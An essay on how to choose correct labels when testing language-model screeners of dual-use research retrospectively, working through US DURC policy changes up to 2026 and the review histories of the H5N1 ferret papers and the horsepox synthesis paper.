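# Which label counts as correct when experts split on famous dual-use studies

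## What a retrospective screener test is and what its label can mean

Dual-use research is legitimate scientific work whose results other people could use to cause harm. The usual example in the life sciences is experimenting on dangerous viruses, which may help a country prepare for an epidemic but may also help someone start one. Nearly all biology is dual-use in this loose sense, so policymakers use a narrower term, dual-use research of concern (DURC), for life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

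A screener is a program, now usually a language model, that reads a research proposal or paper and flags it, rates it or recommends an action based on its potential for misuse. A retrospective test checks whether a screener works by running it on past studies and comparing its answers with the answers the test counts as correct, which are called labels. The source of the labels, such as a board's decision or a panel of experts, is the reference standard. Deciding what each label should be takes much more effort than running the comparison, because experts, boards and journals disagreed about the best-known past studies.

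### Who reviews dual-use research

The present system grew out of the anthrax letters of 2001. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) traces how US policymakers shifted their attention from dangerous organisms to dangerous knowledge. In 2003 a report of the US National Academies, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including work that raises a pathogen's virulence or its ability to spread, and called for a review of such work before it starts. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), established in 2004, advises the federal government but cannot bind journals.

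NSABB separated DURC from dual-use research in general in 2007. Research counted as DURC if, on current understanding, one could reasonably anticipate that someone could directly misapply its findings, products or techniques to endanger public health, agriculture, the environment or materiel. NSABB gave no measure for "reasonably" or "directly". Rappert notes that in its work NSABB believed in rigorous, value-neutral calculation but also admitted that judgments of dual-use potential would be subjective.

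Several people and institutions apply such definitions at different stages of a study. The lead scientist assesses the project first. In US institutions that fall under the policy, an institutional review entity of at least five people then assesses it. Funders may also do so. Three British funders, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, adopted procedures for this in 2005. Journals are the last to assess the work. In 2003, 32 editors, most of them American, agreed on voluntary guidelines for modifying or rejecting a paper whose potential harm outweighs its benefit to society.

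These bodies hold different powers. An institution can change or stop an experiment, and a funder can refuse to pay for it. By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the experiment is over, and the editors can only publish the paper, decline it, or ask for redaction, which means publishing it without specified details. A screener could help at any of these points, but the useful output would be different at each. The most recent proposals concern funding. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper that may not have been formally peer reviewed, recommends that federal agencies adopt defined criteria that both experts and AI systems could apply.

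### Why test builders turn to famous cases

Ordinary review files contain almost no positive cases. Rappert collected figures from two publishers. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to American Society for Microbiology journals after they adopted the 2003 guidelines, 3 went to additional biosecurity review. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biological submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. At those rates, someone building a test with twenty flagged manuscripts would need between about 53,000 and 107,000 submissions. Publishers and funders also release little about the results of their reviews.

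The unflagged manuscripts are hardly better as test material. Rappert attributes the low counts partly to how reviewers look for and describe security problems, so a paper that nobody flagged may be harmless or may pose a risk that reviewers missed. A screener that flags such a paper could therefore be right or wrong.

Unlike the files, famous cases have a published text, named participants, written arguments and a known outcome, but there are few of them. Rappert observes that policy discussion has repeatedly returned to a short list of experiments: a modified mousepox virus in 2001, the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and the papers on H5N1 avian influenza in ferrets, which became a public controversy in late 2011. The synthesis of horsepox virus has since joined the list.

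However, a long public record usually comes from a dispute. NSABB first recommended redacting the H5N1 papers, then recommended publishing revised versions, and different journals reached different decisions on horsepox. From here on, a contested case is one on which qualified reviewers gave different answers to the same question. The question must be the same because a fair part of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from comparing answers to different questions.

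### Category, risk and action

A label can record any of three separate things: whether a study falls in a category that a policy defines, how large the risk of misuse is, or whether the responsible people should publish, redact, withhold, or stop the work.

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. In 2016, a federally funded veterinary laboratory tests whether a livestock virus on the government's list can escape the licensed vaccine, and finds that it can to a small degree. A second vaccine still protects the animals, earlier papers already describe the methods, and the manufacturer needs the result to update its product.

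| What the label records | Answer in the invented case | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Category: is it DURC under the 2014 policy? | Yes | The virus is on the list, the experiment has a listed effect, and misuse could seriously damage agriculture |
| Risk: how large, on a scale from 1 to 5? | 2 | Misuse is unlikely, the paper adds little to earlier ones, and a countermeasure exists |
| Action: what should the journal do? | Publish in full | Vaccine makers and veterinary services need the result |

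"DURC: yes" and "publish: yes" are both correct here. The DURC category depends on the harm misuse could cause. The risk rating also depends on how likely misuse is and how well countermeasures work, and the recommended action depends on all of these plus the benefits and the alternatives.

A careless test can score these correct answers as errors. Suppose a screener answers "DURC, publish", and the test builder reduces everything to "concern" or "no concern". If the label comes from the institution's finding of DURC and the builder reads "publish" as "no concern", the test marks the screener as having missed a dangerous paper. If the label comes from the journal's decision to publish and the builder reads "DURC" as "concern", the test marks the same answer as a false alarm.

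Conversely, a project can fit no listed category and still give a reason to act. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess as many as they liked of four past projects from iGEM, an annual student competition in synthetic biology. US policy would not have required a formal DURC review of any of the four, because none involved a listed agent, toxin or experimental outcome. The iGEM organizers nevertheless regard one of them, a modified fungus for killing cockroaches, as a near miss, and they added new rules the following year.

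The study also shows how to ask about risk and action separately. Participants first worked through the official definition of DURC and a series of questions on harms and benefits. They then rated the project's overall DURC risk from 1 to 5, its benefits on a second scale, and finally how necessary each of eight possible measures was. The measures included more training, closer monitoring, a plan for communicating the results, and changing or stopping the project. The experts disagreed about both risk and measures, and on some projects their risk ratings covered four of the five points. However, a rating of "DURC risk" mixes category with magnitude, since a reviewer who gives a 2 may mean "not really DURC" or "DURC, but minor". A test builder would do better to ask first whether the project is DURC, yes or no, and then how large the risk is.

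The definition alone probably doesn't settle even the category. In the same survey, the researchers gave participants the government's definition of DURC and asked what percentage of current synthetic biology has the potential to be DURC. The experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100%. Only 17 experts answered, and an estimate for a whole field is cruder than a judgment on one paper. Still, people who can differ that much given the same definition will not reliably agree on the category of a difficult case.

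### The category depends on the policy in force

The definition has also changed. A category label is correct only relative to a policy, and the United States has changed its policy several times since the H5N1 dispute began.

The 2012 policy set duties for the federal agencies that fund research, and the 2014 policy extended oversight to the institutions that carry it out. Both used a list of fifteen agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect. A project that combined a listed agent with a listed effect needed a review to decide whether it met the definition of DURC. The 2024 policy widened the scope of review and merged this system with the separate oversight of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning pathogens that an experiment has made more likely to cause a pandemic. The definition of DURC had also changed by then. In 2007, NSABB's version covered research that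 someone could "directly" misapply to pose "a threat", while the later version covered research that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat.

Greene and colleagues point out that under both the 2014 and the 2024 policy, a project off the lists could still be DURC. "DURC: no" in an old record may therefore mean either that reviewers examined the study and found that it did not meet the definition, or that nobody had to examine it. A retrospective test can use the record as a negative only if reviewers examined the study.

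The 2024 policy had little time to operate before Executive Order 14292 called for a replacement in May 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, announced in its *Implementation Update* that the order superseded the policy as NIH had been applying it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* defines gain of function broadly, as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. The order used the narrower term "dangerous gain-of-function research", which, in the wording the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, covered work on disease-causing agents or toxins that enhances their pathogenicity or increases their transmissibility. NIH suspended or ended its support for projects that met this narrower definition.

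The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, and describes it as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. The policy mentions DURC only in the titles of the older documents it replaces. Its main category, dangerous gain-of-function research, has two conditions. The work must achieve, be intended to achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, a changed host range or the re-creation of an extinct agent. It must also be work that "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

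| Policy | Main category | What follows from a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | DURC, with mandatory review for listed agents and effects | An assessment of risks and benefits, and a plan to manage the risks |
| 2024 | DURC, together with pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | An assessment and a plan, over a wider range of research |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Suspension or end of federal funding |
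| July 2026 | Dangerous gain-of-function research | No federal funding |
| July 2026 | Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Review by an independent body before any federal funding |

Under the older policies, reviewers who put a study in a positive category then discussed what to do about it, but under the 2026 policy that classification settles whether the study can receive federal money. Reviewers therefore now do part of the weighing of risks and benefits when they assign the category. Under a footnote to the definition, they must weigh a study's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. In 2026 the invented vaccine study would clearly involve one of the seven outcomes, the weakening of an immunization. Whether it met the second condition would depend on how much damage to herds and trade the reviewers thought possible, and on how they valued the help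 to the vaccine maker. The same text that was DURC and publishable in 2016 could, ten years later, be ineligible for federal funding, go to the independent body as a potential case, or pass.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson (2026) treats it as settled that the policy prohibits experiments like those on H5N1. That is a reasonable reading of the list of outcomes, but it is less secure as a label because someone still has to judge whether the second condition is met, and supporters of the H5N1 work would contest that judgment.

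The definitions also depend on expert opinion. Research "has the potential" to produce an outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and outcomes that they think possible but highly unlikely do not count. When experts disagree, applying the policy therefore still depends on the judgment in dispute. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the federal preparedness agency, presents the policy as a "single, clear standard". But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, even some scientists who favor tighter rules feared that the vague wording would complicate matters.

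The policy's other category, international research of concern, depends mainly on where the work takes place, who takes part and how good the local oversight is. Identical protocols can receive different labels if only one of the laboratories is in a country the government has listed. A screener that reads only the scientific text therefore cannot assign this label correctly, however good it is at biology.

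It is still partly unclear how agencies will apply the policy. One section gives them 120 days to issue implementation guidance, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, which end on 16 January 2027. NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter period and keeps potential dangerous gain-of-function projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the pause in September. In a summary of 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) reported no agency guidance and noted that a complete stop, including privately funded work, would need further legislation.

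A test builder can legitimately label an old case by the policy of its own day or by today's, depending on the test's purpose. The older policy suits a comparison with the historical reviewers, and today's policy suits a screener that will sort new proposals. Either way, the screener should receive the text of the chosen policy's definition, because otherwise the test partly measures which policy the model has memorized best.

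### What each case record needs

The fair unit for a screener to judge is a case version, which is one text of a study together with its date, the information available and the options open to those who judged it. The study's name alone is not enough to identify a case. A complete record also includes who judged the case version and what they answered. The table gives these six fields for the invented vaccine study.

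| Field | Entry for the invented case | Error if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The manuscript as submitted | The screener reads the printed article, from which editors may have removed the passages in dispute |
| Date | March 2016, with the 2014 policy in force | The builder applies a definition that did not yet exist |
| Information available | The manuscript, the referees' reports and a letter from the vaccine maker | The screener works with less than the reviewers had, or with more |
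| Options open | Publish, redact or decline | The screener recommends stopping an experiment that is already over |
| Who judged | Five outside reviewers, advising one editor | One editor's view passes for the view of a board |
| Answer | On action: four for full publication, one for redaction | The builder reads "published" as "not DURC", or loses sight of the dissent |

The field for information causes the most trouble with famous studies. Reviewers sometimes know things that never enter the public file. For example, participants at a World Health Organization meeting on the H5N1 papers in February 2012 heard non-public details of the experiments. The new US review body will add to the problem, because intelligence and law enforcement agencies will be able to supply it with information, and its yearly public reports will leave out whatever might compromise security. Those reports may eventually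 give test builders new cases, but this field will be partly blank.

Too much information also distorts a test. Greene and colleagues gave their reviewers condensed, anonymized packets of four to eight pages that left out iGEM's own risk assessments and its efforts to manage the risks. Human reviewers could therefore judge an obscure student project without knowing what happened afterward. A language model may have been trained on hundreds of articles about H5N1 or horsepox, and deleting the authors' names from a paper will not remove what the model learned about the outcome.

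### Where the labels can come from

Four reference standards can supply the answer. The first is the final decision, meaning the last one that determined whether and in what form a study appeared. Some test builders may prefer to check it against later events. The second is consensus, which keeps only the cases on which a set share of reviewers, the consensus threshold, gave the same answer. The third is a new expert panel, which reads a fixed version of the case and answers a question that the historical reviewers may never have faced. The fourth is the spread of expert opinion, which yields a graded label that records the share of reviewers behind each answer.

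## The H5N1 ferret papers: two recommendations on two versions

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It hardly ever spread from person to person, but health officials feared that it might evolve to do so easily. In 2011 two NIH-funded research groups made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his group's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*.

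NSABB first asked for the H5N1 ferret papers to be redacted, then reversed its recommendation when it reviewed different manuscripts, with more information and apparently fewer options. A test builder therefore has two versions of the case, each with its own label, rather than two contradictory labels for the same research.

### The first recommendation

Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on NSABB, writes in *H5N1: A Cautionary Tale* that the White House's national security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which asked the board for advice. *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012), a *Nature* article republished by Scientific American, reconstructs the review. Eight members received the manuscripts on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them afterward. The rest of the 22 voting members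 soon joined, and over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended redaction, the first restriction it had ever proposed.

NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made this public a month later. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the public health benefits and their safety measures more fully. HHS agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors.

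In *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, Keim (2012), NSABB's acting chair, told a Senate committee in April 2012 that the board had unanimously opposed full publication of the papers but had recommended redaction "by a split vote". He gave no count and did not describe what the dissenters wanted. Since nobody favored full publication, they presumably wanted a stricter or different kind of limit. Most accounts make the vote sound simpler. In *Science*, Berns and Casadevall (2012) and twenty fellow members wrote that the board was "unanimous" that the papers should appear only with their details greatly limited. The review article *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* also reports a unanimous vote against full publication, though it dates the vote to December.

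The record shows unanimous support for the label "do not publish in full", but only majority support, of unknown size, for the label "redact". A test that keeps only cases with high agreement could therefore include the first label and exclude the second, although both come from the same review.

The members judged that the harm from publishing the details outweighed the benefits, mainly because a virus of this kind could cause a severe pandemic if it spread between people and stayed as deadly as it was. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, told *Nature* that he had disliked the idea of redaction at first, but the expert analysis the board collected persuaded him that the experiments were too easy to repeat.

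The board made the same recommendation for both papers, even though it knew the viruses differed. According to the article in *Science*, only one of them had remained highly pathogenic, meaning able to cause severe disease. In *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers*, Asia Research News gave notice of an interview in which Keim explained why the board wanted Kawaoka's paper redacted even though that virus was not highly pathogenic.

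### The WHO consultation

Redaction depended on a way to get the missing details to the health officials and scientists who needed them. The US government had promised to set one up but had not managed to. On 20 January 2012 the authors and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in some of their work, and the two journals held the papers back.

WHO then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. According to its report, they read the full and redacted versions of each manuscript under tight security and heard short presentations by the researchers. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the report.

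The list of participants, reposted on the blog Avian Flu Diary (*WHO releases list of participants*, 2012), helps explain the result. Six of the 22 had a direct stake in the papers: both lead researchers, the head of Fouchier's institute, the editor of *Nature*, a deputy editor of *Science*, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the experiments. Six others directed WHO's collaborating centers on influenza. Indonesia and Vietnam, where the virus was circulating, sent four people between them. One participant was an ethicist, and only Keim was listed as a member of NSABB. No participant was listed as affiliated with a security or intelligence agency.

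WHO also gave this group a narrower question than NSABB had faced. It asked for practical solutions on access to the findings and handling of the viruses, and told participants not to debate the wider social concerns. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, because setting up a system to share the redacted details would take too long. They preferred full publication "from a public health perspective", but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety.

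Not everyone agreed on that last point. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) quotes WHO's Keiji Fukuda as reporting consensus on every major point except full publication, which Keim and Fauci did not support. *One Study, Two Paths*, a news feature from the same year, says all 22 participants signed a call for full publication. Fukuda's account deserves more trust because he gave it at the press briefing as the meeting ended and named the two who disagreed. A test builder who relied on the feature would wrongly record the panel as unanimous.

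Even with two dissenters, the WHO consultation matters for labels because its participants read the original manuscripts. Those manuscripts therefore have two recommendations on record, NSABB's to redact them and the WHO group's to publish them in full later. The two groups had different information and instructions, so this is weaker evidence of disagreement than a split within one panel would be.

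### What the board learned before it met again

Fauci and others at the WHO meeting asked the authors to revise their papers and resubmit them to NSABB. At a public meeting in Washington on 29 February, Fouchier tried to correct what people believed about his virus. His two main points, as Cohen (2012) reported in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, were that ferrets infected through the air had not died and that the virus spread less well than seasonal flu.

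Observers disagreed about whether this was news. According to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* (2012), the journalist who first reported the research found Fouchier's account consistent with what he had said in September 2011, while the virologist Vincent Racaniello found it inconsistent. Fauci told Cohen that the point was overwhelmingly to clarify the old data rather than to add new data.

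*Science* contacted seven board members, and all of them said the clarifications had not initially changed their views. Casadevall said this was because the laboratory had still made a virus that could spread between mammals. Something more than Fouchier's public remarks probably persuaded a majority a month later, although the seven may not have been typical of the board.

### The March votes

The board met at NIH on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts in silence and then questioned the authors. They also saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field and heard a classified briefing from US intelligence officials. On the first day the government issued its new DURC policy, which covered H5N1.

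NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records two votes. The board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 that the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's should appear, "but not as currently written". The journal would first have to obtain several scientific clarifications. The majority also warned against adding information that would help someone build a highly pathogenic virus that can spread through the air between mammals. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggests that the warning referred to results Fouchier had described at the meeting but had not put in his paper.

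For the revised Fouchier paper, the majority's recommendation was closer to "publish after clarifications, with no further enabling detail" than to "publish in full," which is too simple a label.

The board found that publishing the revised manuscripts "still presents dual use research concerns". As in the invented vaccine case, a recommendation to publish does not mean that a paper is not DURC. In his testimony, Keim called the split highly significant and said that the members who voted for publication were still troubled by the research.

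### Where the majority and the minority differed

The findings list the reasons on each side. The minority's reasons mostly concern Fouchier's paper, since all eighteen voters supported publishing Kawaoka's.

| Issue | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the data soon? | No. The viruses do not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets | Yes, for Fouchier's paper. His virus appears to spread this way and to be as pathogenic as the strain it came from |
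| Would the data help public health? | They may improve surveillance, the assessment of new strains and decisions about vaccines | They may help, but probably not fully in the near term. Natural viruses may evolve differently, and existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain in time |
| What would withholding do? | It could damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparedness depends on | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of publishing are still unlikely to arrive soon |
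| Were the experiments safe? | Both groups worked under rigorous safety conditions | No separate finding |

The first row shows a disagreement about a fact. Both sides read the same manuscript, heard the same author and reached opposite conclusions about whether the virus combined two properties. Both hedged with the word "appear", and according to *Nature* even members who voted to publish were uneasy about how dangerous the virus was. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against publication, had seen nothing to convince him that it was less virulent than the wild strain. Keim pointed out that ferrets are the best available model for human flu but an inexact one, so the airborne virus could be mild in ferrets and still be dangerous to people.

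This fact mattered so much because of the rule the board applied. In the March findings, NSABB supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause a significant and near-term risk, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. Under that rule, anyone who thought the data were not immediately enabling had a strong reason to vote for publication. Members had explained the first recommendation more simply, saying that the harm of publishing exceeded the benefit. A screener given one of these rules could reasonably judge the same text differently from a screener given the other.

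The two sides disagreed less about benefits. Nobody denied that the research might help, and the minority mostly doubted how soon and how directly it would. A screener's output could therefore correctly describe the benefits as uncertain and still match either side's position.

### The dispute over the agenda

Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board, that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked the letter, which appears in *Biological Security* (2012), the record of a hearing by the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

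CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) details the complaints of Osterholm, who directs the center that publishes CIDRAP News. He wrote that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves and had an interest in the outcome. He also complained that nobody involved in front-line surveillance had spoken, so the claimed benefits went untested. He called the classified briefing "incomplete" and "useless", partly because it ignored the danger of careless researchers copying the experiments. He added that he was not alleging a sinister motive.

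CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports Patterson's reply of 25 April. She wrote that the board's members were experts themselves, and that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had brought knowledge of surveillance. She said many members had told her the briefing was thorough, and that NIH had sent the board the draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comment from Osterholm. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) quotes her as writing that "there was no 'right answer' towards which we sought to steer the committee".

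Outsiders cannot settle most of this, because the briefing is still classified and the two sides contradict each other. Maher (2012), in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, reports that Osterholm had recommended disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite, while Patterson wrote that NIH had received no suggestions from him. Relman also found the process unbalanced and thought he had too little time to assess new data that had not yet been peer reviewed.

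The 12–6 vote accurately records the board's advice. But if the presentations were one-sided, as Osterholm charged, it is weaker evidence of what eighteen well-informed experts would have concluded after hearing both cases. The charge has less force for Kawaoka's paper, because Osterholm voted to publish it.

Osterholm had written as if NIH had asked the board to reconsider its earlier advice. Patterson answered that the board's task was to judge the revised manuscripts and the other data presented at the meeting. She meant this as a defense of the agenda, but it is also her most useful point for labeling, because it implies that the March votes did not overrule the November ones, which were on different versions of the papers.

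### Redaction and the options left in March

In its written instructions for the March meeting, the board was asked whether it would recommend communicating the information "and if so, to what extent", which left room for redaction. In practice the choice seems to have been narrower. According to *Nature*'s reconstruction, NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out a quick system for sharing the details selectively. It became clear to members that redaction was "effectively off the table", which left full publication or none. Maher reports the same.

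Kenneth Berns, another board member, told *One Study, Two Paths* that the board changed its recommendation because nobody could make redaction work. Keim and several colleagues said after the vote that they would still have preferred publication with controlled access to some of the data.

Removing an option can change votes without changing anyone's opinion of the risk. A member who ranked redaction first, full publication second and withholding the paper last would vote for redaction in November and, once redaction was impossible, for publication in March. A member who also ranked redaction first but preferred withholding to full publication would vote no in March. Eighteen people who all still wanted redaction could therefore have split 12–6. There is no record of how many members reasoned this way.

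A test builder who copies the written instructions into the prompt therefore gives the screener a choice that the board probably did not have. If the screener answers "redact" for the revised Fouchier paper, its answer counts as wrong if the label is "publish", even though the acting chair preferred redaction.

### Acceptance and publication

Collins and the HHS secretary accepted the advice on both papers in April. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) is dated 19 April on NIH's website, but the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council list it under 20 April. Collins noted that the Dutch government was still doing its own review of Fouchier's work, so US acceptance did not yet clear that paper for publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May. Fouchier's paper was still unpublished when *Nature* reviewed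 the affair on 25 May. *Science* published it later.

The final decision was thus to publish both papers without redaction. Without further argument, neither that decision nor anything that happened afterward shows whether the earlier advice was mistaken.

### Did the board reverse itself?

The same board opposed full publication of this research in November and supported it in March. Journalists immediately called the March votes a reversal, for example in CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), and Keim told the Senate that the board had "shifted its position". Calling it a reversal is fair in one sense, but a test should count a reversal only when the same question gets two different answers, and nearly everything about the question had changed by March.

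| | Autumn 2011 | March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Original manuscripts | Revised manuscripts |
| Information | The manuscripts and the expert analysis that the board gathered | Also the authors' answers, unpublished field data and a classified briefing |
| Options | Publish, redact or withhold | In practice, publish or withhold |
| Policy | NSABB's definition of DURC from 2007, with no federal policy to enforce it | The same definition, and a new federal policy |
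| Voters | A board with 22 voting members | 18 members |
| Form of the advice | One recommendation for both papers | A separate recommendation for each |

The evidence that the new text mattered comes from Keim. *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant flu papers?* (Yong, 2012) reports that he suspects the board would have rejected the original versions again, even with the new evidence. This is a guess about a vote that never took place, but Keim had chaired both reviews. Yong reports that the revisions contained no new data, only clearer wording, including a plain statement that ferrets infected through the air had survived. Fouchier said that the original had contained this fact, though less explicitly, and that some board members had misunderstood it.

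That explanation fits Fouchier's paper better than Kawaoka's. The members who wrote in *Science* in January believed that Fouchier's virus had stayed highly pathogenic, and in March the majority no longer thought so. At least some members seem to have changed their minds about that fact. But the board had known from the start that Kawaoka's virus was milder and had recommended redaction anyway, so something else must have changed its recommendation on his paper. The most likely cause is that redaction was no longer an option, though new information about the benefits may have contributed. With only two choices left, members who saw little danger in Kawaoka's virus could agree to publish his paper, while they divided over Fouchier's.

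The new policy also affected at least one voter's thinking. Keim told reporters that he had always worried about the next experiment and that the government would now be watching for it, which a screener could not learn from either manuscript.

These changes all came at once, so nobody can separate their effects precisely. Even so, the board's two recommendations answered different questions. Its members did split on a single question in the 12–6 vote, when eighteen people judged the same text on the same day with the same options. The revised Fouchier paper is therefore a contested case in the strict sense.

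### Labels for the four case versions

All four versions support the same category label, and their labels differ only on what the journals should do. The board found dual-use concerns in both the original and revised manuscripts, though it never voted separately on whether either paper met the definition of DURC.

Matching those labels to the right text is harder. The board's members had orders to destroy the manuscripts they received in 2011, and most test builders will have only the printed articles. The printed Fouchier paper is yet another version, because the board asked for clarifications before publication.

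| Case version | Board's vote | Label for action | Limits of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawaoka, original, autumn 2011 | Unanimous against full publication, split on redaction | Redact | Most of the WHO group preferred full publication of the same text |
| Fouchier, original, autumn 2011 | Unanimous against full publication, split on redaction | Redact | The WHO group's preference applies here too, and some board members had misunderstood how lethal the virus was |
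| Kawaoka, revised, March 2012 | Unanimous for full publication | Publish in full | Redaction was apparently unavailable |
| Fouchier, revised, March 2012 | 12 to 6 for publication | Publish after clarifications, without further enabling detail | Contested, and redaction was apparently unavailable |

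## Horsepox synthesis: journals that decided differently

Horsepox virus is a close relative of the virus that causes smallpox, but it doesn't infect people and has probably died out in nature. In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta in Canada, made infectious horsepox virus from DNA they ordered from a commercial supplier. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work and hoped to turn the virus into a smallpox vaccine.

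Critics feared the method more than horsepox itself, because someone who could build the smallpox virus from DNA would not need an existing sample. The virus no longer exists in nature, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold it.

Two journals turned the paper down before *PLOS ONE* published it on 19 January 2018. Only the *PLOS ONE* decision came with a published judgment of risks and benefits, so it is the only one of the three that supports a label for action, although a test builder might record all three, as two labels of "do not publish" and one of "publish".

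### What WHO and the Canadian authorities decided

Since 2001, Evans had served on the WHO committee that oversees research on the remaining smallpox stocks. He told its members about the synthesis at their annual meeting in November 2016, in a talk added to the agenda at the last minute. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist attending for the first time, called it "a unilateral act" in NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018).

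Evans disputes that he surprised WHO. While serving on another of its working groups in 2015, he declared that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesizing a poxvirus. But Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, writes that nobody sought the smallpox committee's approval and that the committee heard of the work only after it was complete. These accounts can both be true, since declaring a possible contract is different from submitting an experiment for review. The committee never ruled on the experiment or the paper, so this episode provides no label. WHO ended Evans's membership in 2017 after he declared his work with Tonix, which looks like a decision about a conflict of interest.

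The authors obtained approvals in Canada. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, report that they had all required institutional approvals and a legal review, and that four federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Case Study*, add that the university had given Canada's public health agency a plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity risks, as its license required.

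These approvals should not count as four more votes for publication. The university's lawyers checked only whether publishing would break any law, not whether it was wise. Nobody has published what the agencies were asked or what they answered. Inglesby also cites a WHO report in which Evans said the authorities might not have fully appreciated that some steps could need regulation or approval. If he was right, their consent is weak evidence that they had considered the risk of misuse.

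### Two rejections without published grounds

Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* reported in August 2017 that two leading journals had rejected the paper, but gave no reasons. According to NPR, at least one journal noted that the manuscript would raise biosecurity concerns. Gregory Koblentz, who directs the biodefense program at George Mason University, wrote in Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research* that other journals had rejected it "at least in part" because of such concerns. *Science* and *Nature Communications* are the journals usually named, but none of these three accounts confirms them. A case record should leave the names blank until the editors' letters are available.

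The missing grounds matter more than the missing names, because an editor can decline a paper like this for several reasons.

| Ground for declining | What the editor has decided | Label for action |
|---|---|---|
| Too little new knowledge | The paper does not suit this journal | None |
| The burden of a special review | The journal does not want to spend the effort | None |
| Risk of misuse | The likely harm exceeds the benefit | Do not publish |

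NPR's description fits either of the last two rows. An editor who writes that a manuscript "raises biosecurity concerns" may think it is too dangerous to print, or may not want the work of finding out whether it is. Koblentz's "at least in part" allows for mixed reasons, such as a journal rejecting a paper because it was only moderately interesting and would be troublesome to review. To label such a rejection "do not publish", a test builder would need to know that the journal would have accepted the paper if it had carried no risk.

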